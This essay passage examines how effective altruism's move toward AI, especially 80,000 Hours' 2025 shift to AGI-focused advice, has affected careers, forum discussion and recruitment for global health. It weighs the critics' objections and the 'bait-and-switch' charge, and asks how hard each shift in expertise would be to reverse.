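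The approach also leaves out anyone who rejects the funder's right to choose. Crary's view could in principle be given a share of the budget, but she would object to a billionaire's foundation deciding how much justice to fund. Someone who believes the money is a debt would have a similar objection, because the rest is still owed after half is paid.

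## What is lost when careers and attention move to AI

Most people have one career at a time, so they can't divide their work between health and AI as easily as a foundation can divide its budget. Grant totals don't include these career choices. Effective altruism has supplied global health with people as well as money, including founders of new charities and amateurs who publicly check the professionals' arguments. Some of that help has disappeared since 2025, even though health funding has recovered.

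### The careers charity that chose AI

The careers charity 80,000 Hours announced in March 2025 that it would concentrate on helping the arrival of AGI go well. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gives three reasons. Staff thought AGI could plausibly arrive within years, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They saw a chance to influence it before governments and companies settled on laws and norms, and they thought the charity could help many more people take that chance.

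The charity had called AI the world's most pressing problem since 2016, so its ranking of causes stayed the same, but it would now do less for the others. It would do "little to no investigation" into careers unrelated to AI and would probably publish no new articles on other subjects for the foreseeable future. It accepted that this would leave those areas more neglected. The charity kept its old articles online, though less prominently, and went ahead with a book version of its general career guide.

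Two weeks later its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, said that about 80% of podcast episodes would be about AI, up from about 40% over the previous two years. The job board would list fewer global health jobs, and staff would rely on evaluators such as GiveWell to find them so that staff could spend their own time on AI jobs. Advisers would still talk to people interested in other problems, but those applicants would face a higher bar.

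The advice service changed least, because it already favoured people interested in AI. The change to the podcast was probably a bigger loss for other causes. One listener pointed out that a single episode can bring workers and donations to a neglected problem, and doubted that many of those people would otherwise have worked on AI. If so, most of what the other causes lost did not go to AI safety.

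### The objections and Bowerman's reply

When 80,000 Hours (2025) posted the news on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nick Laing, who works on global health in Uganda, objected that the post barely acknowledged how people in other fields would feel. He also thought the strategy might undermine its own goal, because the charity could perhaps get more good people into AI by helping readers compare causes, with AI clearly ranked first, than by giving them one answer.

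Another commenter, Rockwell, wanted the AI work to go ahead under a new name, arguing that no small project could quickly replace thirteen years of trust, search rankings and refinement. An organiser of a University of Chicago student group expected to stop sending new members to 80,000 Hours for advice. Some critics agreed with the charity about AI. One, who works on AI full-time and mostly accepts strong longtermism, still thought central organisations should not bet everything on one cause, and cited a survey in which about 30% of effective altruists said they would not have got involved if the movement had not focused on their top cause.

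Bowerman apologised to Laing the next day and wrote that he had come to effective altruism through global health himself. But he said the charity's purpose was to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to bring people into effective altruism. He thought every option was a bet, including letting visitors leave the site without learning how urgent the charity considered AI. A colleague added that there was no separate non-AI division to spin off, since the whole organisation had been moving towards AI for years.

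This is a good answer to anyone who thinks 80,000 Hours owed the movement a neutral service, but it doesn't settle Laing's second objection, which is about what works. Romain Barbe, who co-founded a French giving organisation, wrote that he found effective altruism through 80,000 Hours and would have skipped a site about AI careers. He later gave the largest share of his donations to AI. Nobody in the discussion knew how many people had followed the same path. AI is a less abstract worry now than when Barbe started, so a site about it may attract people it would once have put off. The charity planned to test different ways of presenting itself to visitors, which should help answer the question.

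### A request to commit to changing course

Ten days after the announcement, a commenter asked 80,000 Hours to say in advance what would make it return to its broader work. The commenter suggested, for example, AI investment falling below a stated amount or models failing to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. The charity had said it would look for signs that the plan was going wrong, but that its threshold for changing the overall approach would be "reasonably high".

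In a 2025 announcement, 80,000 Hours called AGI by 2030 plausible. Some time after January 2026, the charity changed this to "within the next decade" on its own site. It explains in a footnote that it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and it gives neither period a probability above half. Its strategy is the same, and it still says on the page that it is planning to identify the warning signs.

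The revision is modest. AGI in 2033 would still be a short timeline, and a few extra years make it more useful to recruit people now, since they would have time to learn the work. But a charity that sets no threshold for reconsidering can accept one small delay after another and never reconsider.

Investment and benchmark scores are both weak tests of an AI timeline, but even if better tests pointed to a longer one, 80,000 Hours might not resume its work on global health. It put AI first in 2016, when most of its staff expected AGI much later than they do now. A commitment to change course if timelines lengthen would reassure health advocates more by naming the work that would restart.

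### Fewer replies to posts about global health

Attention is harder to measure than money, but Laing (2026) tried to measure it in *GHD discussion here is slowly dying*, using data from the Effective Altruism Forum. Global health and development (GHD) had held steady at about one in 20 posts. Comments per GHD post had fallen from over six in December 2022, when he joined the forum, to about two in March 2026. Moderators had picked out only two GHD posts in the previous year.

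Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, checked whether the whole forum had become quieter. The time people spend on the forum and the number of posts were both slightly higher than in early 2021, so time per post had hardly changed. Over the same period, comments per global health post fell 78%, from about nine to two. Grilo suspects that the forum as a whole saw no such fall, but he did not count comments on other subjects, and people may now read as much as before while replying less.

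AI is an obvious explanation for the decline, and Laing lists it, but the timing only partly fits. Comments had already dropped from nine to a little over six by the end of 2022, when ChatGPT was a month old and 80,000 Hours had not yet changed course. Laing also has the impression that discussion of animal welfare has become much livelier. If he is right, the growth of AI did not crowd out every other cause, and part of the decline must come from something about global health itself.

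Laing's other explanations, and those in the replies, are mostly about where the conversation went. Some of it has moved to newsletters and private chat groups. One commenter mentioned a workshop that same week where staff of effective altruist organisations and academics debated how to measure wellbeing. Another argued that people used to post partly to find jobs or funding and now have better places to look for both. Others said that the evidence had become too technical for amateurs, or that the easiest questions had been answered. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and we can't tell from Laing's figures which ones are.

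If the discussion has moved to professionals' meetings, global health may have lost little of its thinking, but outsiders have still lost a place to check it. Laing worried about this because so much of the movement's money still goes to health. That worry has grown because, within nine months of his post, Coefficient Giving committed several billion dollars more to GiveWell's programmes.

### Whether the movement recruited donors under false pretences

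In *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* (Techdirt, April 2024), the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt claims that effective altruism's founders intended from the start to use global poverty to attract people and then lead them to AI. Weiss-Blatt relies on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman and on old forum posts.

Some of the posts are damaging. In a 2011 discussion with a high-school student, an influential member of Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, wrote that the group that became 80,000 Hours should talk publicly about lives saved, "let hardcore members hear about x-risk" (existential risk), and later direct resources to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered only because it drew people towards "the actual plot". In 2020 a former community organiser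 described feeling that an 80,000 Hours adviser had a hidden agenda to push AI.

These posts show that some influential people wanted to recruit with one cause and promote another, but they are much weaker evidence that the founders shared such a plan. In 2012 MacAskill wrote that existential risk dwarfs global poverty, but he also observed that newcomers often change their minds after hearing the arguments, as we would expect if they found the arguments persuasive. Weiss-Blatt also quotes a 2019 guide that warned organisers against a bait and switch and told them to mention a range of causes. By then 80,000 Hours had been publicly ranking AI first for three years.

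Donors to the Against Malaria Foundation also got what they paid for, because their money bought nets. People who gave the effective altruism movement their time or loyalty have a stronger complaint. *The sad decline of effective altruism* is by one of the first people to take the Giving What We Can pledge, which then meant giving 10% of one's income to charities that help the global poor. One of Crary's (2024) main concerns about the movement is that it has lost its early public focus on extreme poverty and animal suffering.

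Most of the incriminating posts date from 2011 to 2015, long before short timelines became common. If Weiss-Blatt is right, short timelines sped up a change that some leaders already wanted, and longer timelines would not reverse it.

The charge also makes the 2025 announcement look better. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied to the student organisers that if 80,000 Hours had strong views about where its advice led, saying so was far better than appearing open-minded. The charge is a problem for health advocates too. Laing argues that global health is a good way into effective altruism, and that without it fewer people may end up working on animals and AI. Keeping health prominent for that reason would come close to the practice Weiss-Blatt condemns, so health advocates would do better to defend the work for its own results.

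In October 2025 MacAskill proposed that effective altruism take on the whole transition to a world with AGI, including neglected problems such as the use of AI to seize power and the moral status of AI systems. He preferred this to letting the movement fade away, its job done, or fall back on its established causes. He was at least open about his priorities. The proposal would broaden the movement's AI work beyond preventing extinction, but it offers little to someone worried about global health, since the new subjects would compete with it for the same readers and graduates.

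### Why a mistaken shift is slow to reverse

A field can't save expertise for later the way a funder can save money, though the saved money might buy fewer nets. Suppose a field has 100 specialists, loses 10% of them each year and recruits ten replacements. If recruitment halves for five years and then returns to normal, the field shrinks to about 80 specialists and takes another six or seven years to make up half the shortfall. The 25 missing recruits would have stayed ten years on average, so the field loses 250 years of work, nearly three-quarters of it after recruitment has recovered.

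The numbers are invented. 80,000 Hours never supplied more than a tiny share of the world's health workers, and ministries and local organisations train and employ nearly all of the people who hand out bed nets. The move to AI would mainly harm the small groups that effective altruism helped to build, such as researchers who compare programmes and founders who start new ones.

New projects are especially exposed. Replying to Laing, someone who had recently joined a young global health project reported finding almost no funder within the movement that would accept an application. The movement's global health fund had stopped indefinitely, and GiveWell and Coefficient Giving did not take unsolicited proposals. Laing named a few smaller sources and thought it reasonable for friends and family to pay for the first steps. Chan Hulshof describes a trap in which donors wait for strong evidence before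 funding a project at scale, but the project can't produce that evidence until someone takes a risk on it. A few years without donors willing to take that risk would leave GiveWell with fewer new programmes to choose from in the 2030s, however much money it had by then.

Other organisations can fill some of the gap. Probably Good, a smaller careers service that covers many causes, was restarting its individual advice when 80,000 Hours changed course. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's local groups and runs its conferences, wanted general career advice to exist but said it didn't have the staff to provide it. One commenter reasonably observed that new advisers can enter the field if funders will pay them. They would still have to earn the reputation that made students trust 80,000 Hours.

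A movement that feels short of time may also be slower to notice its mistakes. Arden Koehler, who runs the 80,000 Hours website, accepts that shorter timelines make people feel they have less time for debate and more need to act under uncertainty, and thinks this is a reasonable tradeoff for a movement that exists to do good rather than to discuss it. But the people most likely to spot an error about timelines are those who doubt them, and they have less reason to stay in the movement.

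### Whether delay on AI is just as hard to undo

People who favour the shift can use the same example, because AI safety specialists also take years to train, and a shortage of them could do permanent harm. If AGI arrives in 2032, it will be too late to recruit the researchers who were needed in 2027, and laws and company practices may be hard to change by then. If AGI arrives in 2050 instead, the global health field will have had time to rebuild, though that won't help the people who died in the meantime. For a donor or worker who thinks a short timeline is a serious possibility, this difference is a strong argument for moving some people now.

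The argument for moving careers to AI depends on those people making AI safer, which is as uncertain for careers as it is for grants. The argument is also weaker for students. A student who chose a degree in 2026 because of 80,000 Hours would graduate around 2030 and need a few more years to become an expert. If AGI comes by 2030, health loses a future specialist and AI safety gains almost nothing. The choice helps AI safety only if AGI takes longer, which 80,000 Hours now thinks is more likely.

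Experienced people can be useful much sooner. Koehler hoped that the new focus would reach older people, who might be motivated more by a sense of urgency than by the charity's earlier message. An epidemiologist or a former health official could start work on AI policy or AI-related pandemic risks within months. The case for moving is therefore strongest for people like them, but they would also take a health programme the longest to replace.
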